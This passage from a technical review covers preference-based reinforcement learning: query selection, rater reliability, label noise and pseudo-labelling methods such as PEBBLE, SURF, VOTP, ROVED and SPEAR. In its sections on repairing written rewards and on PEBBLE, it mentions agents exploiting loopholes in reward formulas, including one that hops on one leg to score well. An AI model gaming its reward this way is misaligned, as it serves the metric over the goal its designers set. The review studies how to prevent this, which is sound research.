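where $I(Q)$ is the information gain and $c(Q)$ is the cost of asking. The cost can reflect the time an answer takes or how many similar questions the rater has already seen. If even the best query has a negative net value, the learner stops.

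For example, a designer might decide that one bit is worth 50 seconds of the rater's time. A hard question that provides 0.30 bits and takes 20 seconds then takes time worth 0.40 bits, for a net value of −0.10 bits. An easy question that provides 0.20 bits and takes 4 seconds takes time worth 0.08 bits, for a net value of 0.12 bits, so the learner asks the easy one. The method doesn't supply this exchange rate, and a different one would change both which questions the learner asks and when it stops.

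Bıyık and colleagues present the stopping rule as optimal, which is right for any list of questions fixed in advance. Such a list can't provide more information than its questions would provide separately, so if no single question is worth its cost, no list is either. A learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better.

Suppose a robot's owner is equally likely to be a cook or a gardener, and answers questions about the other subject by tossing a coin. A question about kitchen or garden tasks then provides 0.5 bits on average. Asking which of the two the owner is, with a 10% chance of a wrong answer, provides 0.53 bits. If every question costs 0.6 bits, the rule ends the questioning at once, because no single question provides that much. But once the owner has answered which they are, a question about the subject they named provides 0.9 bits on average,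 so the two questions together provide 1.43 bits and cost 1.2.

The rule also relies on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty, so a learner with an overconfident reward model will stop asking too early. And because the rule counts all information about the reward as useful, the learner can keep asking about things that don't affect behaviour, such as the pear in the food-robot example.

### Rankings, ties and reasons

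Asking raters to rank several clips, rather than choose between two, can also make better use of their time. Four clips can go in 24 orders, so a full ranking can provide up to 4.6 bits. Sorting the same clips by pairs takes up to five comparisons, which means up to ten viewings instead of four. But to rank the clips together, the rater has to keep all four in mind, and a mistake about one clip can put three of the six implied pairs in the wrong order.

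Allowing ties raises the maximum information in one answer from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, and raters no longer have to guess when they see no difference. The B-Pref experiments showed that ties can help the agent learn, but only if the training method uses them. In MultiPref, a set of human judgements on language-model answers, about 26% were ties, and many training methods would discard them.

In the colour-swap tests by Hwang and colleagues, 200 labels with reasons worked about as well as 2,000 without. On those tasks, giving reasons would therefore save time unless it made each answer take more than ten times as long. Most tasks should benefit less, because the tests were designed so that choices alone would mislead the reward model.

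Raters can also say how strong a preference is. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, and the rater needn't compare those two. However, stating the strength takes extra effort, and raters may differ in what they mean by "slight" or "clear".

### Inferring strength from response times and agreement

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the strength of a preference from information that a project may already have. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response time is an obvious measure to use. But some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, and uses only the order of the times.

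Let $s_j$ be the reward model's predicted lead for the option that the rater preferred in comparison $j$. Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits the model to make that order likely:

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero, which always comes last. Including it pushes every predicted lead above zero during training, so the model learns which option won as well as by how much. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With two comparisons and predicted leads of 1.7 and 0.5, the model gives the observed order a probability of 0.42 if the larger lead belongs to the faster answer and 0.17 if it belongs to the slower one.

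In the first tests, Kaufmann and colleagues trained small networks on 50 simulated comparisons with simulated response times. The table shows accuracy on unseen comparisons. (The drift-diffusion rater follows a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it triggers a decision.)

| Simulated rater | Choices only | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
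| Bradley-Terry errors | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the standard method's accuracy or strength estimates with 61% to 83% of the data. But misleading response times made its results much worse, and with shuffled times it did clearly worse than a method that ignored them.

That is roughly what happened with real people's response times. On MultiPref, a standard reward model scored 52.6% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Using response times lowered the score to 47.2%, about the same as using random preference strengths (47.7%). The times were almost unrelated to how far raters agreed, with a correlation of −0.08 for a typical rater. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the raters' other tasks, rating several qualities and writing justifications, added noise to the times. Using the strengths that raters stated themselves gave 53.2%,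 too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

Ranking comparisons by how closely raters agreed worked better, raising the score to 55.6%. Four people had judged each MultiPref comparison. The method matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

That result used fewer comparisons but more human judgements. The standard model used one person's answer per comparison, while the agreement signal needed all four, so using 70% of the comparisons took 2.8 times as many judgements as the full standard set. Using 30% still took 1.2 times as many, and the agreement method then scored only 41.2%. Using agreement is a good idea if the judgements already exist, but if a project still has to buy them, these results favour collecting one answer each for more comparisons.

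Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether strength helps train agents on three simulated robots and a driving task in which a car merges onto a motorway. They used 5,000 simulated comparisons per task, 1,000 of them for validation. They measured strength as the exact difference in true return, so these results show how the method could perform with perfect information about strength.

| Task | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, ResponseRank | Final reward, choices only | Final reward, ResponseRank |
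|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.5% | 99.8% | 5,084 | 5,345 |
| Swimmer | 94.8% | 97.9% | 21 | 168 |
| Walker2d | 99.6% | 100.0% | 2,532 | 2,364 |
| Merging | 84.5% | 84.3% | 11.6 | 12.1 |

ResponseRank has a better average on three of the four tasks, but each average comes from only five runs. The largest gain, on Swimmer, has a 95% margin of error of about 200 points.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

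Even a careful rater can produce misleading labels by judging segments on something other than their total reward, which the usual version of Bradley-Terry assumes people compare. In the delivery game, every step loses a point, each coin adds a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. A van that has driven three steps towards the destination has a total of −3, and one that has driven three steps in the wrong direction and collected three coins has a total of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, people should prefer the second van, but many would prefer the first because driving towards the destination was the better decision.

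Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared two models of how people choose between segments. One is based on each segment's total reward, and the other on the quality of its decisions, measured by how much it loses relative to the best possible play. They taught all participants the true reward, then tried to get some of them to choose as one model or the other predicts. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first for a control group and then for the group they tried to influence.

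| Intervention | Total reward | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score for each segment | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teach people to apply the model | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reword the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

The most worrying result in the table is that in the control groups, which had no intervention, the assumption behind most preference-based reinforcement learning predicted people's choices little better than chance. The game probably exaggerates the problem, because most segments lasted only three steps and often ended before the destination. In longer segments, the total reward would include more of the consequences of good decisions.

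Displaying the scores requires knowing the true reward, so it was only a proof of concept. Rewording the question takes no extra work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" brought people's answers significantly closer to the total-reward model. Asking which path reflected better decisions had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging that. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, except the one that displayed scores, which had about 40.

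Answers that fit the model better usually led to better rewards, with one clear exception. Teaching people to compare total rewards raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 76%, but the rewards learned from their answers often produced poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a constant in the reward that comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine. The constant matters here because the van can end the game by reaching its destination.

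Teaching also takes time. People who learned a model took roughly 30 minutes over the same 50 comparisons, about twice as long as those who didn't. Better data may make up for some of that time. The researchers discarded the answers of one of the 11 people they had taught to judge decisions, and of nine of the 19 in the control group. Including the time of people whose answers were discarded, each usable set of answers took about 33 minutes with teaching and 28 without. With so few people, the difference in discards could be due to chance.

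The alternative is to change the model to suit the raters. Judging decisions came naturally to them, and those taught to do this agreed with the rule more than those taught to compare totals (6.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). But a learner using this model has to estimate the best possible play under each candidate reward, so it saves the raters' time but needs more computing.

### Choices that people don't remember

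In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and then had to justify some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One rater chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the rater praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Some people wrote reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap, and 40% showed some awareness of the trick during or after the task.

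The experiment suggests that asking people to justify their answers is a weak check on the answers. Reasons of this kind may also be less useful for training than the short, correct ones that helped Hwang and colleagues' robots. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap came after people had chosen, and a normal project would have recorded the original choice. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of unreliable labels, although some of that disagreement may reflect stable differences in taste.

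In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately swapped some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on it, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model still ordered more than 61% of unseen pairs correctly. But its average margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell much faster than its accuracy. The margin had halved by the time 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with 33% for the larger model.

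Bradley-Terry explains why the two measures diverge. If people prefer one answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of the labels is swapped, the data show a preference of

$$p' = s + (1-2s)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$, this is 0.66. The better answer still wins most of the time, so a model with enough data puts the pair in the right order, but the margin it learns falls from 2.2 to 0.7. Swapped labels are harmful because each label provides less information, not because the margin is smaller. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2s)^2$, which is 1.6 if 10% of the labels are swapped and 6.3 if 30% are.

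Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were swapped. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

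The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's ordering of 40% of test pairs, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. Swapping every label on the close pairs is harsher than ordinary noise, because a rater who guessed would get half of them right. It's closer to what would happen if raters shared a bias that made them get every close comparison wrong.

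### Combining raters of unequal reliability

Asking several people the same question removes some errors, but a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time.

Crowdsourcing methods can avoid this by giving each rater's vote a weight of

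$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the rater's accuracy. The weights here are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the two weaker raters can't outvote the stronger one. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Throwing out people who fail a comprehension test is a crude version of the same idea.

A project can estimate accuracy by including some questions with known answers, but those use up raters' time without teaching the learner anything new. It can also use the rate at which raters agree. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, and their errors are independent, then

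$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

In the example, the first rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three agreement rates give three equations. If the raters are better than chance, solving the equations recovers their accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% without anyone needing to know the correct answers.

The method's weak point is that it assumes raters make errors independently. Two raters who always prefer the longer answer will agree with each other, so the method will weight them as experts. It will also treat someone with unusual but consistent preferences as unreliable. That is reasonable if the question has a correct answer, such as which robot is closer to the goal. If the question is a matter of taste, the weights favor some people's tastes over others', and it may be better to learn separate rewards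 for different people.

### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated raters have none of these problems, so results that depend on them should be treated with caution. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wanted to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good flying but can't always explain it. Collecting enough answers from pilots would have been expensive, so the researchers tested the method with formulas instead of people.

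The method learns a reward in the form of a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that a person can read. Bewley and colleagues used it to train agents to fly a simulated jet on three tasks: following another aircraft, chasing one, and approaching a runway. Each task used 1,000 comparisons. Compared with an agent trained on the true reward formula, the typical loss in performance was 12%, 4% and 5%, respectively, of the gap between that agent and a random policy. Neural networks had almost no loss, but people can't read the rewards they learn.

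In the chase task, for example, one tree had learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50, as the formula did, but had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20. A pilot who read the tree might notice the omission and correct the tree without answering more queries.

The method still performed well when up to about 20% of the simulated answers were wrong, and when the simulated rater gave more weight to the end of each flight. But these tests varied only how the rater applied a known formula. The learner also had 30 measurements of each flight that included everything in the formulas, so it was always possible to learn a correct reward. A real pilot might care about something the measurements leave out, disagree with other pilots, or answer differently after an hour.

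Experiments with simulated raters also don't show how long people would take to answer. Most flights lasted about 20 seconds, so a pilot would need about 11 hours to watch both flights in each of 1,000 comparisons for a single task. The researchers had needed several hours to write formulas that produced sensible flying, so preferences might not have saved any time on these tasks. Asking pilots makes more sense if fewer answers are enough. In the simulations, performance didn't drop much with 250 comparisons, which a pilot could watch in under three hours.

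## Replacing labels with other information

A learner needs fewer human labels if it can get some of its information elsewhere. The agent's own recordings show how its environment responds to actions, a designer may already have a rough reward formula, and a vision model can estimate which of two clips looks closer to success. None of these sources matches the rater's preferences exactly. The error from having few labels shrinks as more are collected, but errors from these other sources remain until labels correct them.

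The delivery robot's true penalty per jolt, $w$, is 0.5. With a consistent rater ($\beta = 20$) and well-placed queries, the typical error in estimating $w$ from $n$ labels is about $0.1/\sqrt n$. A designer who guesses 0.45 is off by 0.05, which is about the typical error after four labels. A learner with only one label should therefore rely on the guess, but with 100 labels, doing so would make the error about five times as large.

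The methods below give a learner something new to learn from, whereas STAR makes it more cautious with the labels it already has.

### Reusing the agent's own experience

The 2017 agents learned only from fresh experience, because the rewards attached to old steps went out of date whenever the reward model changed. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recalculates the reward of every stored step each time it refits the reward model, so the agent can keep learning from all its experience without extra work from the rater.

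PEBBLE also delays the first query. An untrained agent twitches at random, and people can learn little from comparing two clips of twitching. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore explores for a reward of its own,

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those it has stored. The reward is high in places unlike anything the agent has seen, so the first clips that the rater compares are more varied.

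With 1,400 simulated labels on each of three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method with up to 2,100 labels couldn't match the same method trained on the true reward. On the four-legged Quadruped, rescoring old experience improved performance a lot, and the early exploration improved it further. The researchers also rated behavior themselves, using 50 queries to teach a one-legged robot to backflip and 200 to teach the Quadruped to wave a leg. An agent trained on the benchmark's reward formula got top scores by hopping on one leg, and 200 human queries were enough to make it walk on both.

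Neither technique adds information about what the rater wants. Rescoring applies the reward model's errors, as well as its correct scores, to the agent's whole history, so PEBBLE still does badly when labels are very scarce, as it did with 60 labels on Walker Walk.

### Pseudo-labels from the reward model

The agent's recordings also contain many pairs of clips that no rater has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label these pairs. If the model gives one clip at least a 99% chance of being preferred (99.9% on some tasks), *SURF* records that prediction as a pseudo-label and trains the model on it as if a rater had given it. Each training batch draws four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, but many of the unlabelled pairs fall below this threshold.

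Training a model on its own confident predictions would change it very little if the clips stayed the same. At a prediction of 0.99, the push on the reward totals has a strength of only 0.01. But SURF also crops the clips in each pair, taking stretches of equal length from different starting points, and keeps the label. The model may be much less confident about the cropped clips, so it has to learn a reward that gives the same answer for slightly shifted versions of the same behaviour. Cropping also works on human labels. It assumes that the cropped clips still contain the moment that decided the label, which is reasonable for walking but riskier for a clip in which a robot drops a cup at the very end.

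On a window-opening task, SURF with 400 simulated labels matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to do so. On Walker Walk, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Performance fell slightly when batches contained seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, and also fell when the confidence threshold dropped to 95%.

A confidence test protects the learner only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and with ten labels it may not. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded behaviour with ten labels per task. On one dataset from a hopping robot, adding SURF's pseudo-labels cut the score from 36.5 to 9.3, below the 28.0 scored by an agent whose reward was zero everywhere. Luu and colleagues attribute the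 drop to confirmation bias, in which the model trains on its own early mistakes and becomes more confident in them.

### Pseudo-labels from a video model

Luu and colleagues avoid this circularity by taking pseudo-labels from outside the reward model. Their method, VOTP, uses a network already trained on a large collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips that show similar motion get similar lists.

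To label a new pair, VOTP matches its two clips with the clips that a person has already judged. It divides the judged clips evenly between the two new ones so that the total distance between matched clips is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. It can also split a judged clip between them. When VOTP labels one new pair at a time, as in the simulations, its score simplifies to

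$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(a_k^{+} - a_k^{-}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of human labels, $a_k^{+}$ is the share of the preferred clip in pair $k$ that goes to the first new clip, and $a_k^{-}$ is the same share for the rejected clip. Suppose that in eight of ten labelled pairs, the preferred clip goes to the first new clip and the rejected one to the second, and that the other two pairs are reversed. The score is then $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$, which suggests that the first new clip is better. VOTP discards pairs with scores close to zero. Luu and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each set of tasks, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in simulation.

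The table shows results with ten simulated labels per task. The robot-arm figures are success rates in per cent, and the other two tasks use a benchmark score where 100 is expert performance.

| Task | Accuracy of VOTP's labels | Zero reward | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 98.8% | 19 | 32 | 65 | 66 | 73 |
| Hopper | 90.3% | 54 | 89 | 66 | 106 | 105 |
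| Door open | 93.1% | 60 | 37 | 74 | 84 | 79 |
| Drawer open | 97.4% | 61 | 36 | 58 | 71 | 83 |
| Plate slide | 95.2% | 38 | 15 | 23 | 58 | 56 |
| Sweep into | 67.0% | 47 | 36 | 41 | 58 | 66 |

On all four robot-arm tasks, a reward learned from ten labels alone led to worse results than a zero reward, because a badly fitted reward pulls the policy away from the decent behaviour in the recordings. VOTP raised the ten-label agents' average success rate from 31% to 68%, but it is fairer to compare that with the 51% achieved with a zero reward.

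VOTP's labels were least reliable for sweeping an object into a hole. Only 67% were correct, a weak signal given that guessing would get half right. VOTP still beat the zero reward in task performance, but LiRE, a competing method that ranks the judged clips and uses no unlabelled ones, did slightly better, at 64%. Perhaps the video network doesn't capture the small differences in position that separate a good sweep from a bad one. Luu and colleagues warn more generally that any bias in the video model may carry over into the reward.

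They also tested VOTP on a real robot arm, with five human labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer.

| Method | Lift banana (5 labels) | Open drawer (10 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recordings | 20% | 40% |
| Human labels only | 50% | 50% |
| VOTP | 80% | 70% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so VOTP's lead over human labels alone is three successes on one task and two on the other, which could easily be chance. The label counts also leave out most of the human work. Judging ten pairs of clips would have taken a minute or two, but to produce the recordings for each task, someone steered the arm by keyboard through dozens of attempts, about half of them successful.

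### When wrong pseudo-labels outnumber correct answers

Whether 67% accuracy is good enough depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors partly cancel out, but systematic ones teach the model something false.

Suppose the delivery robot's rater compares pairs of clips in which one drive is faster and the other is smoother, and prefers the smoother drive in 18 out of 20 pairs. A vision model also labels 200 such pairs, but picks the faster drive in 160 of them because it looks like more progress towards the destination. The table shows the Bradley-Terry model's estimate of the smoother drive's lead in total reward. The last column shows the error that the learner would estimate if it treated every label as the rater's.

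| Labels | Share favouring the smoother drive | Learned lead | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human | 90% | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 20 human, 200 pseudo-labels | 26% | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| 20 human, 2,000 pseudo-labels | 21% | −1.3 | 0.05 |

With human labels alone, the learner predicts the correct preference with fairly low confidence. Adding pseudo-labels reverses the prediction, and confidence in the wrong preference grows with the number of pseudo-labels. A rule that selects uncertain pairs for human labeling would then stop selecting these pairs.

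In general, the reward comes out the wrong way round if

$$m(2q-1) > n(2p-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of pseudo-labels, $q$ is the share of them that are wrong, $n$ is the number of human labels and $p$ is the share of those that are right. Here the left side is 120 and the right side is 16. It would take more than 150 human labels to outvote 200 pseudo-labels, and more than 1,500 to outvote 2,000. The learner could instead give each human label more weight, but with 200 pseudo-labels the weight would have to be above 7.5. If the vision model had been wrong in only 20% of these pairs, the 200 pseudo-labels would have left the lead at 1.4, which is too small but has the right sign.

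An overall accuracy figure could easily hide the problem. If the vision model also labels 3,800 pairs in which one drive is both faster and smoother, and gets all of those right, its accuracy over all 4,000 pairs is 96%, which is higher than VOTP's accuracy on most of its tasks. The quickest check is to test the learned reward against the 20 human labels alone, since it now contradicts 18 of them.

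### Learning how the environment responds

The agent's recordings can improve a reward model without supplying any labels. In 2023, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, argued that people judge what an action leads to, while a standard reward model scores each state and action without any knowledge of what happens next. Their method, REED, trains part of the reward network to predict the next state, using every step the agent has taken. Two actions with similar results then look similar to the reward model, so a label about one also tells it something about the other. (Pretrained language models bring far more prior knowledge of this general kind to their reward models.)

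Metcalf and colleagues describe the gain as tenfold, with 50 labels producing results that otherwise took 500. The figures below are average returns over all of training, as a share of the return of an agent given the true reward. All the labels came from an error-free simulated rater. The two versions of REED differ in how they train the prediction.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels |
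|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 21% | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Quadruped Walk | 38% | 56% | 65% | 31% |
| Cheetah Run | 35% | 86% | 63% | 70% |

The tenfold claim holds for one version of REED on the Quadruped, nearly holds for the Walker and is overstated for the Cheetah. With 50 labels, REED still performed much better than PEBBLE, except for the contrastive version on the Quadruped.

On robot-arm tasks, the distillation version often collapsed. It trains the network to predict the next state's code, and the network can do this perfectly by giving every state the same code, which then contains no information about the state. This is more likely when successive states look similar, as they do when an arm moves slowly over a table. The contrastive version has to pick the true next state out of a set of candidates, which is impossible if they all have the same code, and it didn't collapse.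 With 2,500 labels on a button-pressing task, it reached 49% of the true-reward return, compared with PEBBLE's 37%.

### Starting from behaviour that is probably bad

Random behaviour is nearly always poor, so a reward model can learn from it before anyone is asked to compare anything. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gave every step the lowest reward possible in the environment, and trained the reward model to reproduce these values. The agent then practises for a while before the first query, so that its behaviour changes and the rater doesn't have to judge more of the same.

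They added this head start to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. At their 5% significance level, chance alone would explain only one or two such results. When numerical ratings replaced comparisons, 60 ratings were enough to match the final performance of an agent given the true reward on walking and running tasks.

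Some of the invented rewards are bound to be wrong, because a randomly moving robot is sometimes upright and a good walker passes through many of the same postures. Muslimani and Taylor measured this bias and found it small for their random data. It would be larger for recordings from a partly trained agent, or in a task where doing very little is already close to right, such as holding a cup still. The method also requires knowing the lowest reward, which is easy on a benchmark but harder when the reward exists only in a person's head.

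### Repairing a written reward

People who can't write a perfect reward can often write one that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written formula and learn only a correction to it,

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. If the formula is wrong in only a few situations, there is much less to learn for $g$ than for a complete reward.

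The method trains a policy on the current reward and asks the rater to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. The reference policy needn't be good. If the written reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably exploit it, and the comparison will show the rater the exploit. This finds useful pairs with little extra effort, because optimising the policy also searches for loopholes. If the two policies don't differ enough for the comparison to be informative, the algorithm can compare two others that might still be optimal.

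Suppose the written reward gives a reckless delivery 8 and a careful one 5, and the rater prefers the careful one. The correction has to close a gap of 3, but a single label doesn't show whether the reckless delivery scored too high or the careful one too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that written rewards usually err by giving too much reward for something, so they add two penalties to the usual loss. The first discourages any correction to pairs that the written reward already orders correctly. For pairs it orders incorrectly, the second discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's score, so the method mainly lowers the score of the reckless delivery.

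On benchmarks designed to provoke reward exploitation, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and consistently produced better policies. If the true total reward is linear in known features, the method's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as does the regret of an earlier method that learns the whole reward.

The assumption can fail when the designer's formula leaves out something good. If the careful robot also waits for people to cross, and the formula doesn't reward this, the method first penalises the other robot's driving, some of which may have been fine. The two penalties fade over time so that later labels can correct this mistake, but correcting it uses up labels. People also have to compare whole trajectories, which take longer to judge than short clips.

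### Starting from demonstrations

A demonstration shows the agent good behaviour before it has learned any reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had agents imitate expert play first and then improve through comparisons, so the early queries could show something better than random play. The combination beat imitation alone on seven of nine games. Luu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test on a real robot. The robot lifted the banana in two of ten attempts after copying the recordings, and in five of ten with five comparisons added.

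Somebody has to supply the demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for PEBBLE's unsupervised exploration. An agent that starts by copying an expert also tends to produce variations on that expert's approach, so the rater may never see a very different and better one.

### Deciding when to ask the costlier rater

A learner with two raters, one accurate and the other unreliable but requiring less labor or compute, has to decide which queries to send to the accurate one. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, a method in which the accurate rater can be a person or a large vision-language model, and the unreliable one is a vision-language embedding model. The embedding model turns an image and a sentence such as "open the door" into lists of numbers, and scores the image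 by how similar the two lists are. The pseudo-label marks the clip with the higher total score as preferred.

ROVED decides whether to ask by checking each pseudo-label against the reward model. If the reward model gives the cheap rater's choice a probability of $P$, their disagreement is

$$D = -\log P.$$

The learner compares $D$ with an upper threshold fixed at 6.9 and a lower threshold that starts lenient and becomes stricter during training. In the table, the lower threshold is set to 2 for illustration.

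| Reward model's probability for the pseudo-label | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Above 14% | Trains on the pseudo-label |
| Between 0.1% and 14% | May ask the expensive rater |
| Below 0.1% | Reverses the pseudo-label and trains on that |

The expensive rater labels pairs on which the two models conflict, unless the reward model is so confident that the learner uses its label instead of the cheap rater's. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as asking about uncertain cases, but the earlier selection rules used uncertainty in a different sense. When the reward model gives both options in a pair about even odds, the disagreement is only 0.7, so with these thresholds the learner accepts the cheap label.

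The expensive rater answers 250 queries at the start. After that, the learner draws 128 new pairs every 3,000 steps and sends at most 32 to the rater. The rater's answers also train two small networks on top of the embedding model, which correct the model's scores for the current task. These networks also learn to infer which action led from one image to the next.

On most of the eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many labels from the oracle, the rater whose use it tries to reduce. For opening a drawer, it needed 80% fewer. When ROVED started with an embedding model already corrected on door opening, drawer opening took 2,500 oracle labels, compared with PEBBLE's 25,000, though this count appears to leave out the labels used for door opening. In another test, the oracle was Gemini-Pro-1.5, a large vision-language model that takes about five seconds per query. Halving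 its 20,000 queries would save around 14 hours if they ran one after another.

In two variants, the success rate rose at first and then fell, because the embedding model's labels became misleading as the policy changed. One variant never corrected the embedding model, and the other corrected it using only the rater's labels, without also training it to infer actions. A third variant sent randomly chosen pairs to the rater. It did worse than the full method but still reasonably well, and it could beat PEBBLE with the same number of rater labels. Some of the reduction in rater labels therefore comes from using the embedding model's labels, regardless of which pairs the rater sees.

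The filter misses mistakes that both models make. In the example of the fast and smooth drives, a reward model trained on the 20 human labels gives "faster is better" a probability of 10%, so the filter would detect the conflict and might send the question to the rater. After 200 pseudo-labels, the reward model gives it 74%, so the two models agree and the rater doesn't get the question. The 250 expensive labels at the start help to prevent this. But the reward model trains on 30,000 labels, so if 2,500 are expensive, the cheap ones outnumber them eleven to one.

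### Asking only when the model can answer

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an expensive vision-language model instead of people to answer queries. It mainly focuses on queries that the model leaves unanswered because the two images look too similar. These queries take as long as the others but give the learner no information.

Wu and colleagues measured the problem by giving five models pairs of images from the same recording. The further apart the images were, the more often the models answered, and the more often they were right.

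| Frames between the images | No answer | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer, using the model's own past responses, and scores each query as

$$\Pr(\text{answer}) \times \text{information gain}.$$

A query with a gain of 0.5 bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.10, so the learner ranks it below one with a gain of 0.2 bits and a 90% chance, which scores 0.18. The learner also chooses pairs for each batch that look different from one another. Unlike ROVED, it has no cheap rater to label the pairs it skips, so those pairs get no label.

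On a drawer-opening task, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 queries and 9.1 hours, while a method that picked queries at random took 1,640 queries and 13.6 hours. Nearly all of the saving came from avoiding unanswered queries. The model did not answer 30% of SPEAR's queries and 56% of the random ones, which left 676 and 729 answers. Each answer to a SPEAR query was therefore only slightly more useful for learning than an answer to a random one.

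A test with a simulated version of the model supports this. Final success on the drawer task was 14% with random queries, 21% with queries chosen by information gain alone, 70% with queries chosen only by the chance of an answer, and 81% with the full score. As with human raters, choosing by information gain works poorly when the learner misjudges what its rater can answer. The risk with SPEAR is that it favours visible differences. If two ways of closing a drawer look the same but one slams it, the model will probably decline to compare them, and the learner will soon stop proposing such pairs.

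SPEAR also starts with a borrowed reward. A vision-language model writes a simple formula from quantities that a robot can measure, such as the distance from hand to handle. The agent trains on this formula until its progress stalls, then switches to the learned reward. Across six simulated tasks, SPEAR averaged a final success rate of 89%, compared with 63% for a method that used only a model-written formula. That method was slightly better than SPEAR at opening a window but succeeded 9% of the time at pushing a ball.

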